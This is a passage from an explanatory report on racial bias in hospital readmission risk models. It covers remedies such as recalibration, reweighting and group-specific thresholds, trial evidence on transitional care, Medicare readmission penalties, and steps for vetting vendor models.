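Readmission is probably a better measure of need than cost is. The outcome closest to readmission in the 2019 study is avoidable cost, which covers emergency visits and hospital stays. The model that predicted avoidable cost selected a share of Black patients about midway between the shares selected by the other two models. Hospital stays also appear less distorted than spending in the study's basic figures. The last column below, calculated from those figures, shows each kind of care per active illness.

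| Average per patient per year | White | Black | Black patients' use per illness, relative to white patients' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | – |
| Cost | $7,540 | $8,442 | 29% lower |
| Hospital stays | 0.09 | 0.13 | About 9% lower |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 16% higher |

This comparison is crude because it treats all illnesses as equally serious. The figures for hospital stays are also rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 17%. But if Black patients use hospital beds nearly as much as equally ill white patients, a model that predicts hospital stays will underestimate their need less than a model that predicts cost.

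Readmission depends on reaching a hospital. A patient who needs care but stays home is recorded as not readmitted, the same as one who recovered. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups become ill enough to need readmission, but 95% of these patients in the first group and 80% in the second are readmitted. The recorded rates are 19% and 16%. A model that predicts these rates exactly will pass a calibration test, but it will rate the second group as lower risk even though both groups are equally ill. The patients it overlooks may be the ones who would benefit most from a nurse's call, since they are the least likely to seek care themselves.

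Recorded readmissions can also overstate need. Doctors may readmit a well-insured patient who could have managed at home, and Wang and colleagues suspect that white patients use hospitals more readily even at low risk. If so, white patients' readmission rate overstates their need. Both errors would make the difference in readmission rates between Black and white patients smaller than the difference in their need. But Black patients with no regular doctor may also come back for problems that a clinic could have treated, and it is hard to say whether those readmissions overstate their need or reflect it correctly.

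A hospital can investigate by copying the method of the 2019 study. The hospital would compare Black and white patients with the same readmission score on outcomes that don't require admission, such as death within 30 days or emergency visits that end without admission. Blood tests are less useful here than in that study, because after discharge only patients who come to a follow-up appointment have them. Deaths are the most complete measure if the hospital can link its records to a death register, though there may be too few deaths to compare small groups.

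### Better outcome data and local retraining

If the recorded outcome is wrong, the hospital should correct it before trying other remedies. Recalibration, reweighting and separate thresholds treat the recorded outcome as correct, so they can make a model fit the errors more closely. The hospital can get records of readmissions to other hospitals from a statewide database or insurers. It can also add deaths and emergency visits to the outcome.

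This takes time and data-sharing agreements, and insurers' data cover only their own members. Predicting a broader outcome may also conflict with the hospital's financial interests. Medicare penalises readmissions, so a hospital that ranks patients by their combined risk of readmission, death and emergency visits will spend some of its nurses' time on patients who would never have affected the penalty.

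Local retraining suits a model built on patients from elsewhere. In the Johns Hopkins audit, it narrowed the gaps in error rates in both states. It mainly requires enough local readmissions in each racial group. A hospital with few Black patients might want to add data from other hospitals, but Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* that this can easily backfire.

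One study used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others, then retrained it with 1,000 more patients from a second hospital and tested it again. The best choice of second hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Choosing a hospital with more Black patients, or one whose Black patients had similar records, did not reliably help. But accuracy for a group tended to improve when the added data brought the share of patients the model flagged closer to the share who had the outcome. Developers can check this only by testing each combination on their own patients.

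Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the data carefully and then recalibrating the model for all patients together. Their results support this better for white patients than for Black patients:

| Change in accuracy after adding a second hospital | Black patients | Black patients, recalibrated | White patients | White patients, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
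| Median choice | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Each test has only 400 patients, so a few of them can change a small group's accuracy by several points. The spread of the figures therefore matters more than their exact values.

### Recalibrating each group

If the same score means a different risk in each group, the hospital can correct the scores for each group separately. A common method fits this formula to past patients:

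log-odds of corrected risk = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of original risk)

Each group gets its own *a*, which shifts the scores, and its own *b*, which stretches them. If a fault halved group B's predicted risks in the two-group example, an *a* of 1.07 and a *b* of 1.11 would restore them almost exactly.

The correction changes how patients in one group rank against patients in the other, but not their order within a group. It therefore can't help if the model is poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients in one of the groups. The hospital also needs to know each patient's race to calculate the score, so the objections to including race as a predictor also apply.

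The University of California, Davis, population health model, which ranked Black patients too low, is a candidate for this remedy. It predicts hospital use over the next 12 months, and the health system offers extra support to suitable patients who score 60 or more. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a nine-step framework for finding and reducing bias, which a team there worked on for two years. The steps begin with setting equity goals and involving people who know the affected communities, continue with comparing the model's accuracy by group, and end with monitoring and wider reforms.

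The team tested the model on 114,311 patients. These are the results for unplanned hospital stays:

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Hospitalised | FNR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 60.8% | 7.2% | 20.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 48.9% | 9.8% | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 64.9% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 70.0% | 4.4% | 20.5% |

The results for Hispanic patients are the clearest sign of an error. They were hospitalised slightly more often than white patients, which would normally give them a lower FNR, but their FNR was higher. The figures imply that the model flagged about 6.9% of Hispanic patients and 8.6% of white patients. The FNR was higher partly because the model ranked Hispanic patients less accurately, with an AUC of 0.757 compared with 0.781 for white patients. But flagged Hispanic patients were also more likely to be hospitalised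 than flagged white patients, which suggests that the model scored Hispanic patients too low.

Black patients had the lowest false negative rate of the four groups, yet a third of those flagged went to hospital, compared with a fifth of flagged white patients. In the team's calibration test, Black and Hispanic patients had roughly 14% higher odds of hospitalisation than white patients with the same score, at least near the middle of the scale. Correcting for a difference that size would mean lowering their threshold for flagging from 60 to about 57.

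The team instead kept the threshold at 60 for everyone, because this suited the number of outreach staff and reduced potential bias for some groups, and changed the outreach. Some patients had told the team that other demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times. Staff also had training in how racism affects patients' trust, and improved how they collected data. These changes may well have helped, but the paper reports no error rates or outcomes from after they were made, so its claim that the framework improved fairness is based on the process the team followed. The analysis also left out 21.6% of patients because their data were incomplete, and many of these patients had no recorded race.

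### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting gives some patients more influence on the model during training. One version makes race and readmission statistically independent in the weighted training data. It weights each patient by the number of patients expected to share their race and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do.

In the two-group example, 292 of the 2,000 patients return, so 146 would be expected in each group. The 124 returning patients in group A get a weight of 146 ÷ 124, or 1.18, and the 168 in group B get 0.87. Once the patients who don't return are weighted in the same way, both groups have a readmission rate of 14.6%. This helps if the original difference came from faulty records. But in the example the difference is real, so a model that can tell the groups apart would learn to overestimate risk in group A and underestimate it in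 group B.

Raza (2022), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities*, compared this method with three others on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. The first adjusts the predictors so that the groups look more alike. The second, adversarial debiasing, trains another model to guess a patient's group from the main model's predictions, and penalises the main model when the guesses are right. The third changes some predictions after training. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

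| Method | Balanced accuracy | Ratio of positive predictions between groups | Gap in sensitivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 0.75 | −11.8 |
| Reweighting | 80.2% | 1.01 | +0.1 |
| Adjusting the predictors | 67.7% | 0.91 | −1.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.5% | 0.84 | −2.2 |
| Changing predictions after training | 62.9% | 0.13 | −2.5 |

Reweighting performs best by a wide margin, but there are good reasons to doubt these figures. Raza defines disadvantaged groups by race, sex and age and doesn't report results for them separately, so the effect on Black patients is unknown. The ratio for the last method is 0.13 in the table but above 1.25 in the text. A balanced accuracy of 84% would normally require an AUC of at least 0.84, far higher than readmission models usually achieve.

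In a more careful study of the same records, the AUC was only 0.65. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) propose a multi-stage workflow that checks the data for under-represented groups, predictors that stand in for race, suspicious or missing entries, and changes over time, then applies a correction for each problem it finds.

They tested only two of the corrections, and they applied both together. They added variables that mark missing values, and they weighted patients to bring the racial mix of the training data closer to that of a target population. Unlike Raza's weights, these do not force readmission rates to be equal. The researchers kept all of each patient's stays together in either the training data or the test data. They then repeated the experiment on synthetic Medicare claims.

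| | Diabetes, before | Diabetes, after | Synthetic Medicare, before | Synthetic Medicare, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Largest gap in share flagged, in points | 20.6 | 12.4 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| Lowest group's sensitivity ÷ highest group's | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

In the diabetes data, the corrections made the shares of each racial group that the model flagged more similar, but made its sensitivity, the share of returning patients it flagged, less equal. The lowest group sensitivity was 44% of the highest before the corrections and 29% afterwards. Both ratios are imprecise because some groups were small. One possible explanation is that the corrected model flagged fewer patients overall, which would shrink the gaps in the share flagged without making the model any fairer to patients who return.

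Although the correction improved the Brier score, the model's error was still more than twice that of predicting the same risk for everyone. In the diabetes test data, 11.2% of patients were readmitted, so predicting 11.2% for each of them would score 0.099. In the synthetic data, the gap between groups in the share of patients flagged grew slightly after correction. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An conclude that the corrections involve trade-offs and that the workflow is not ready for clinical use.

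### Adding a fairness term to training

Developers can also build fairness into the training itself. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error. With a fairness term, it minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)

where the gap might be the difference in FNR, and λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. A larger λ produces a smaller gap but usually less accurate predictions. Adversarial debiasing is a variant of this idea.

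The method fits best when developers control the training and trust the outcome data. A hospital can't use it on a vendor's finished model. The method can also close a gap by serving one group worse. In the two-group example, the model could equalise the FNRs by dropping 129 high-risk patients in group B from the list. It would then miss about 39 more patients who return, and nobody in group A would benefit. Developers should check each group's error rates before and after training, not just the gap between them.

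### Setting separate thresholds

Setting a different threshold for each group is the simplest remedy, since it needs no retraining and works with a vendor's model. NYC Health + Hospitals, a public system that serves many low-income patients, tried it on models for asthma and readmission. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) counted the remedy as a success if gaps in error rates fell below 5 percentage points, accuracy dropped by less than 10%, and the number of alerts changed by less than 20%.

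Separate thresholds met all three conditions, but reclassifying only patients near the threshold, according to their group, did not. Mackin and colleagues adjusted the thresholds by race only for the asthma model. For readmission, they adjusted them by insurance, because the gaps were larger by insurance than by race. The result shows that the method is practical, but not how it would affect a racial gap in readmission.

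Thresholds that depend on race also carry a legal risk. A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by clinical decision tools, and hospitals had to comply by May 2025. The rule gives hospitals a reason to look for bias but makes some ways of correcting it risky. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) write in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* that political uncertainty over enforcement makes it hard for hospitals to plan.

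### Equalising the FNR in the two-group example

In the two-group example, the hospital misses 51.6% of returning patients in group A and 28.6% in group B, although every risk estimate is correct. To lower group A's FNR to 28.6%, it has to flag about 29 more of the patients who return. It already flags everyone in group A with a 30% risk, so these patients must come from those with an 8% risk. To find 29 readmissions among them, the hospital would have to flag about 357 people. Because they all have the same score, it would have to choose whom to flag at random.

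If the hospital has no extra staff, it has to keep the total at 600 patients and take places from group B instead. The last column shows the result.

| | No change | 357 more places for group A | Equal FNRs with 600 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, group A | 200 | 557 | 295 |
| Flagged, group B | 400 | 400 | 305 |
| Returning patients flagged | 180 | 209 | 159 |
| FNR, group A | 51.6% | 28.6% | 45.5% |
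| FNR, group B | 28.6% | 28.6% | 45.5% |
| FPR, group A | 16.0% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| FPR, group B | 33.7% | 33.7% | 25.7% |
| PPV, group A | 30% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| PPV, group B | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The main argument for equalising is that a missed readmission does more harm than an unnecessary phone call. With the extra places, a patient in group A who will be readmitted has the same chance of getting help as one in group B, and nobody in group B loses a place. Low-risk patients in both groups have an 8% risk, so giving all the new places to group A also reaches as many readmissions as any other split.

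Opponents can reply that this treats identical patients differently. A low-risk patient in group A has a 45% chance of getting help, while a low-risk patient in group B has none. The extra places are also inefficient. If transitional care prevents one readmission in ten, the hospital has to help 125 low-risk patients to prevent one, compared with 33 high-risk patients. If the total number of places stays at 600, about 95 high-risk patients in group B lose theirs to low-risk patients in group A, and the hospital helps 21 fewer patients who would be readmitted without help.

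Group A has the lower base rate and the higher FNR, like white patients in Maryland and Florida. If a hospital in either state equalised FNRs without adding staff, it would move help from Black patients to white patients.

When the risk estimates are right, the case for equalising is weak, and a hospital with a fixed number of nurses does better by helping the highest-risk patients in either group. The case is much stronger if the 8% is wrong. If many group A patients are readmitted to other hospitals, some of those labelled "low-risk" should already be on the list. A lower threshold would reach a few of them by chance, while better outcome data might let the model identify them.

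## What the gaps mean for patients and hospitals

A high-risk patient whom a model fails to flag is worse off only if the hospital had useful follow-up care to offer. The harm from an accuracy gap therefore depends on whether that care reaches patients and how many readmissions it prevents. Hospitals are also affected financially, because Medicare penalizes them for excess readmissions, and these penalties cost some hospitals much more than others.

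### From the score to a phone call

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that insures the patients it treats, runs one of the best-documented programmes of this kind. Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, describe how it works at 21 hospitals. At six every morning, a logistic regression with five predictors estimates each patient's risk of unplanned readmission or death within 30 days. If the risk is 25% or more on the day of discharge, a case manager makes up to three calls to enrol the patient. Enrolled patients averaged nearly six contacts with the programme over the next 30 days, and almost nine in ten got a referral to a primary care doctor. Kaiser's leaders chose the 25% threshold to suit the number of staff.

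Between July 2017 and December 2018, case managers enrolled only 35.7% of the 39,853 patients the model flagged.

Patients below the threshold got usual care, which varied between hospitals. Staff could add a patient the model had missed, for example because they knew the patient was homeless. They did so for 1.3% of low-risk discharges, or about 2,900 patients. These additions are useful, but too few to make up for a model that misses many people.

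A patient whom a model fails to flag as high-risk can miss care that is worth having even if it doesn't prevent a readmission. In a Swiss trial described below, for example, nurses checked patients' medication lists around discharge and corrected discrepancies for 34% of them.

If a hospital has a fixed number of places for extra care, a patient flagged by mistake takes a place that could have gone to someone else. Extra care is usually harmless, but some of the trials below give reasons not to assume that it is.

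### The number needed to treat

The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many patients a hospital has to help to prevent one readmission. If it helps 100 flagged patients and the PPV is 30%, 30 of them would have come back without help. If the help prevents 20% of those readmissions, it prevents six, so the hospital treats about 17 patients for each one. In general,

NNT = 1 / (PPV × relative risk reduction)

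Alkayali and colleagues used this formula to estimate what the Mayo Clinic's model could achieve if a hospital had places for only some of its patients. They assumed a 20% reduction, based on a meta-analysis of outpatient follow-up, but stress that this figure is an illustration, not a measured effect. They also calculated the PPV separately for each period after discharge, counting only patients who were alive and had not yet returned when it began.

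| Share of patients helped | PPV, days 0–7 | NNT, days 0–7 | PPV, days 8–14 | NNT, days 8–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.3% | 8.6 | 16.0% | 31.3 |
| 10% | 36.4% | 13.7 | 12.6% | 39.5 |
| 20% | 23.2% | 21.6 | 9.7% | 51.6 |

The model is good at finding patients who will return in the first week, but much less useful for deciding whom to call in the second week. By days 22 to 30, the number needed to treat at 5% capacity is 38.6. Alkayali and colleagues suggest recalculating risk after discharge for these later periods, when readmission depends heavily on what has happened at home.

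The value of extra places falls quickly, which the averages in the table don't show. The top 5% of patients include about 38% of those who return in the first week. If the hospital doubles its capacity, only about 14.5% of the newly added patients would have returned in that week, so it has to treat about 34 of them to prevent one readmission. For the next 10% of patients, it has to treat 50.

The first-week figures may be too optimistic for other hospitals, since the same method gave lower PPVs in Boston. Also, if some of Mayo's early "readmissions" were really moves to a transitional care bed, a phone call could not have prevented them.

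In the two-group example, the hospital flags 600 patients, of whom 180 would return. If its help cuts their readmissions by 20%, it prevents 36, so the number needed to treat (NNT) is 16.7. Equalising the false negative rates would take another 357 places for low-risk patients in group A. Those places would prevent about six more readmissions, for an NNT of 62.5. If helping one patient costs $300, each readmission prevented costs $5,000 among the high-risk patients and $18,750 among the low-risk ones.

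This arithmetic assumes that care prevents the same proportion of readmissions at every level of risk. Care would have to reduce a low-risk patient's chance of readmission by 75%, instead of 20%, for giving them a place to prevent as many readmissions as giving it to a high-risk patient. That is unlikely, but smaller differences in benefit are quite possible, and they could change which patients a hospital should help first.

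### Randomised trials

Trials that choose patients by a risk score have mostly been disappointing. In *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, Donzé, John and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,386 patients at four Swiss hospitals, all with a simplified HOSPITAL score of at least 4, to extra help or usual care. The extra help consisted of a medication check, a 15-minute teaching session, help planning an early appointment with the patient's own doctor, and calls from a nurse on about days 3 and 14.

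Within 30 days, 21.0% of the patients who got extra help had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19.3% of those who got usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 2.5 percentage points, or about 13% of the usual-care rate. The 20% reduction assumed in the Mayo calculation is therefore too high for this programme.

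The nurses spoke to about 95% of patients on the first call, so failure to reach patients can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that the calls uncovered problems that needed hospital treatment. On each call, nurses advised about 30% of the patients to see their doctor.

More patients died in the group that got extra help (4.6% against 2.6%). Donzé and colleagues doubt that the programme caused these deaths. That group happened to include more nursing home residents, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left them out.

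Trials using LACE have had similar results. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* (Lee, Low and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of 840 patients in Singapore who had a LACE score of 10 or more and repeated readmissions. It found no significant reduction in readmissions. An earlier trial of a "virtual ward", which gave patients chosen by LACE hospital-style follow-up at home, also had no statistically significant effect. Donzé and colleagues describe it as showing no benefit, while Marafino and colleagues count it among studies with reductions similar to Kaiser's. Both descriptions are defensible, because a small benefit is hard to distinguish from no benefit in a trial of moderate size.

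Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues' *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports the best-known trial in this field, which randomly assigned 800 patients to usual care or to a programme run by the Camden Coalition, a non-profit in one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Coalition looked for patients with repeated admissions, several chronic illnesses and problems such as homelessness or addiction, without using a risk score. Nurses, social workers and community health workers then visited those in the programme at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

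Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of those receiving usual care were readmitted. The trial rules out a reduction of more than about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of the usual-care rate. The programme raised the share of patients receiving food assistance by 4.6 points.

The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by about as much among patients who got usual care. People enter such programmes at an unusually bad time, and many would have improved anyway. Without a control group, the programme would therefore have looked very successful. Readmission models rely heavily on earlier admissions, so any before-and-after evaluation of a programme that uses one to choose patients has the same problem.

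The Camden team aimed to visit patients within five days and get them to a doctor within seven, but managed both for only 28%. Some patients had no stable home or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who took part more fully. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison, because the researchers did not randomly assign how fully patients took part. Some of the researchers also work for the Coalition.

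In a trial of 1,286 patients who had been in hospital with sepsis or a lung infection, none of four kinds of remote monitoring reduced readmissions more than usual care, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Remote monitoring alone fails to reduce readmissions for sepsis, trial finds*. Readmission rates after 90 days ranged from 36.3% to 44.2% with monitoring, compared with 37.8% without. Older patients had more readmissions if they were monitored.

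Transitional care may still work for some patients. Finkelstein and colleagues cite earlier trials in which it cut readmissions by 15 to 45%, mostly among older patients whose lives were less complicated than those of the Camden patients. *Transitional care interventions reduce unplanned hospital readmissions in high-risk older adults* also reports a benefit. That trial targeted high-risk patients who could still respond to early help, and excluded people with cognitive problems and nursing home residents.

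### Programmes in daily use

The Kaiser programme had better results than the Swiss and Camden trials, but the evidence for them is weaker. Its hospitals started at different times over about 17 months, and Marafino and colleagues compared changes in readmission among flagged patients with changes among those below the threshold. The programme was associated with a fall of 2.5 percentage points from an expected rate of 26.9%, a relative reduction of about 9%, or about one fewer readmission for every 40 flagged patients.

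They checked this estimate by comparing patients just above the 25% threshold with patients just below it. A patient at 26% is much like one at 24%, but only the first was assigned to the programme. This comparison gave a reduction of 2.7 points. Both estimates include flagged patients who never enrolled, so the effect on those who did enrol was probably larger. Kaiser's members all have insurance, and the programme might do less for patients who struggle to see a doctor.

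Marafino and colleagues found no clear benefit for patients at 45% risk or more. These patients were supposed to get more intensive follow-up but had barely more contacts than the rest (5.8 against 5.6). Some may also have been too ill for phone calls to keep them out of hospital. *Virtual Transition of Care Clinics and Associated Readmission Rates* reports that patients at moderate risk had fewer readmissions after a video or phone appointment. But these patients chose whether to attend, and those who did may have been more likely to stay well anyway.

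A perfectly accurate readmission model can still select the wrong patients if those at highest risk aren't the ones who benefit most. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the nurses and case managers who use such scores. Kaiser has since tried a model that estimates how much the programme would help each patient. In a randomised comparison among lower-risk patients, the programme's effect on readmissions was too small to distinguish from chance.

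A risk score may have no benefit, or may do harm, without a defined programme for acting on it. Marafino and colleagues describe a trial at 32 general practices in Wales in which emergency admissions rose slightly after doctors received estimates of their patients' risk of such admissions and were left to decide how to use them.

*Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review of 21 studies, could not combine their results into an overall effect. The studies measured different things, and some reported predicted improvements instead of observed ones.

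### What an accuracy gap does to patients

The harm from an accuracy gap depends on how well the hospital's follow-up programme prevents readmissions. If a model's false negative rate is 10 points higher for one group, it misses 100 more of every 1,000 patients in that group who will be readmitted. Missing them leads to 20 extra readmissions if the programme would have prevented 20% of their readmissions, nine if it would have prevented 9%, as at Kaiser, and perhaps none if it resembles the programmes in the Swiss and Camden trials.

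Differences in how often staff enrol flagged patients can matter more than differences in the model. Suppose the model flags 60% of returning patients in both groups, but staff enrol 45% of flagged patients in one group and 25% in the other. Then 27% of the first group's returning patients get help, compared with 15% of the second's. An audit of the score would not detect this gap. If staff enrolled 45% of flagged patients in both groups, the false negative rate for the second group would have to rise from 40% to 67% to produce the same gap.

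There is some evidence of unequal access to follow-up care. *Strengthening the Public Health Partnership and Telehealth Infrastructure* reports that Black and Hispanic Medicare patients were less likely than white patients to be treated at hospitals offering telehealth after discharge. Follow-up is also scarce overall. Medicare has paid doctors for a package of transitional care since 2013, but patients received it after only 10.9% of eligible discharges between 2015 and 2019, according to *Underutilization of Transitional Care Management Service Among Medicare Beneficiaries at High Risk* (Park, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023).

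Little is known about whether the care works equally well for each racial group. In the Camden trial, 55% of patients were Black and 15% were white, so a comparison of the benefit between the two groups would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The Swiss trial recorded nationality instead of race. To detect an effect as large as Kaiser's in one racial group, a trial would need about 4,800 patients from that group in each arm, more than ten times the size of each arm in Camden.

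The most encouraging evidence on race comes from Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public hospital with many poor patients. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) describes a heart failure programme with two main parts. A checklist in the electronic record standardised care for every patient with the condition. A readmission model from Epic identified the patients at highest risk, and a team of heart, addiction and social medicine specialists made individual plans for them.

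Readmissions after heart failure fell from 27.9% to 23.9%, faster than at five similar Californian hospitals, and deaths also fell. In 2018, Black patients had 1.49 times the odds of readmission after adjustment. By 2022, the gap between their readmission rate and the overall rate for heart failure patients had closed.

No one can say how much of this was due to the model, because the hospital introduced it alongside the checklist and the specialist team. The model's developers think that hospitals without predictive AI could still improve outcomes with the automated checklist. The hospital also started with the highest readmission rate of the six, so some improvement was likely anyway. But the hospital did narrow a racial gap in readmissions, which matters more to patients than a gap in a model's error rates. It did so partly by giving all heart failure patients better care, whether or not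 the model flagged them.

### Which hospitals pay the penalties

In HRRP's first year, Medicare penalised 2,210 of 3,263 hospitals. On average, 12.0% of patients at the penalised hospitals were Black, compared with 7.3% at the others, according to *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*. Penalised hospitals were also larger, more often urban and more often linked to a medical school.

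Hospital size may account for part of the difference. HRRP's regression pulls small hospitals' estimates towards the average. This protects large city hospitals less, and many of them treat more Black patients.

The greater concern is safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients. Their readmission rates may be high for reasons they can't control, as *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* points out. A patient with nowhere to store insulin may be readmitted even if the hospital planned the discharge well. The penalty takes money the hospital needs for follow-up care. At this year's average penalty of 0.48%, a hospital with $50 million in base payments loses $240,000, perhaps enough to employ two nurses.

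The figures on race come from fiscal 2013, before CMS began comparing hospitals within five peer groups based on the share of their Medicare patients who are also on Medicaid. A hospital with many Medicaid patients, an excess readmission ratio of 1.04 and $5 million in heart failure payments would have $200,000 in excess payments against a national standard of 1.00, but $100,000 if it were compared with a peer group median of 1.02.

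Other hospitals make up the difference, because Medicare's total savings stay the same. A hospital with few Medicaid patients and a ratio of 0.99 would have had no excess payments under the old formula. It now has $50,000 in excess payments if the median ratio among its peers is 0.98.

Peer groups take account of poverty but not race. Medicaid enrolment is an imperfect measure of poverty because states set different income limits and some people who qualify never enrol. CMS publishes every hospital's payment factor with the annual rule, most recently on its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026). Researchers could combine these factors with data on patients' race to check who bears the penalties that took effect in October 2026.

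### Whether to adjust for race or income

Supporters of adjustment argue that a hospital shouldn't lose money because its patients are poor. Opponents reply that adjustment sets a lower standard for hospitals that treat poor patients and could hide bad care. Whether adjustment is fair depends largely on why those patients return more often. If the cause is poverty, hospitals are penalized for the patients they accept, but if it is bad care, adjustment removes a reason to improve hospitals that many Black patients rely on.

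Adjusting for patients' race would account for only a small part of the differences between hospitals. In Joynt, Orav and Jha's national study, Black patients were readmitted about two percentage points more often than white patients at the same type of hospital. If half of one hospital's patients were Black and a tenth of another's were, this would account for a 0.8-point difference in their readmission rates, much less than the 3.5-point difference between minority-serving hospitals and others. Hospitals penalised in 2013 had a share of Black patients only 4.7 points higher than the rest, which would raise their readmission rate by about 0.1 points.

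Most of the difference must come from something else about the hospitals, their neighbourhoods or their patients' circumstances. Adjusting for income could capture more of it, but can't separate poverty from poor care, because the two often occur at the same hospitals. Peer groups are a compromise that reduces the financial penalty but leaves each hospital's readmission ratio unchanged, so a bad result stays visible.

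*Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates* argues that such adjustments may help but are probably not enough, and that narrowing the racial gap will require knowing which hospital strategies reduce readmissions among Black patients over the long term. It also warns that replacing the separate measures for each condition with a single hospital-wide one would probably penalise more safety-net hospitals, and by larger amounts.

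### Whether HRRP raised mortality

A hospital can lower its readmission rate without improving care. It can send home emergency department patients who should be admitted, or keep them under observation, which doesn't count as a readmission. HRRP doesn't penalise a hospital for patients who die at home, so critics feared that it would lead to more deaths.

Marafino and colleagues cite studies in which readmissions fell after HRRP began, but the reduction may have led to more deaths within 30 days. In the best known, from 2018, Wadhera and colleagues linked the programme to more deaths after discharge among Medicare patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among heart attack patients. The increase was mainly among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away.

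The death rate after discharge may have risen because hospitals sent more dying patients home to hospice care. Suppose that of 100 patients admitted with heart failure, four die in hospital and eight die soon after discharge. If the hospital sends one of the four home to hospice care, three die in hospital and nine die after discharge. The death rate after discharge rises from 8.3% to 9.3%, although the same 12 people have died. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths from the day of admission instead, they found no significant increase compared with earlier trends. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were also rising before HRRP began. MedPAC reviewed the evidence for Congress in the same year and concluded that the programme had not raised mortality.

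The dispute is hard to settle because HRRP began across almost the whole country at once, which left no good comparison group. The case that it caused many deaths looks weak, but a small increase in deaths among patients with heart failure or pneumonia remains possible. These studies cover the programme's early years, when it applied to only three conditions.

Individual programmes show that hospitals can reduce readmissions without increasing deaths. At Kaiser, the odds of death within 30 days did not change. Marafino and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Kaiser receives a fixed payment per member, which gives it a reason to keep people well rather than just lower its readmission count.

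## Approving a model and checking it in use

A readmission model that did well in a published study may do worse once a hospital connects it to its own records, and its accuracy can change again as patients and treatments change. A hospital therefore needs to test the model before staff see any scores, and keep testing it for as long as they use it. Before switching a model on, it can:

1. Get the vendor's documentation and write it into the contract.
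2. Use a checklist to look for likely sources of bias.
3. Run the model on past discharges and calculate its accuracy for each racial group.
4. Run it silently on current patients.
5. Name an owner and agree on the conditions for switching it off.

### Documents from the vendor

In November 2026, Runquist set out four imperatives for health system leaders: govern before deploying a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical workflows, and make disparities visible. Runquist adapted them from existing frameworks and assigned each decision to a leadership role. The article includes an equity checklist to complete before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. It is a viewpoint article and has no evidence that hospitals following the advice end up with fairer models.

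A federal list covers much of what hospitals need to ask vendors for. Since January 2025, vendors of certified record systems have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the vendor will maintain it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, and the post advises hospitals to write disclosure of the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update.

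For a readmission model, the hospital should also ask which returns to hospital the vendor counted as readmissions, whether the model uses race as a predictor, and how many readmissions in each racial group were used to calculate the vendor's accuracy figures. The contract should let the hospital store the scores. Some models update a patient's score every few hours, and auditors need the score that staff saw when they decided which patients to help.

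### The 2022 bias checklist

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* sets out three steps for a hospital: define how it will use a model, collect the published evidence, and then answer 12 questions about six sources of bias. The paper's text gives the number of questions as 11.

| Source of bias | What the hospital asks |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the predicted outcome a good stand-in for patients' health needs? |
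| Model design | Could design choices favour one group? Are important predictors missing? Does the model correct for bias? |
| Population | Do the patients in the training data resemble the hospital's own? |
| Measurement | Do the predictors and the outcome mean the same thing for every group? Is one group missing more data? |
| Validation | Do studies report accuracy for each group? |
| Human use | Could staff respond differently to the same score? Could accurate scores still widen disparities, or make decisions less certain? |

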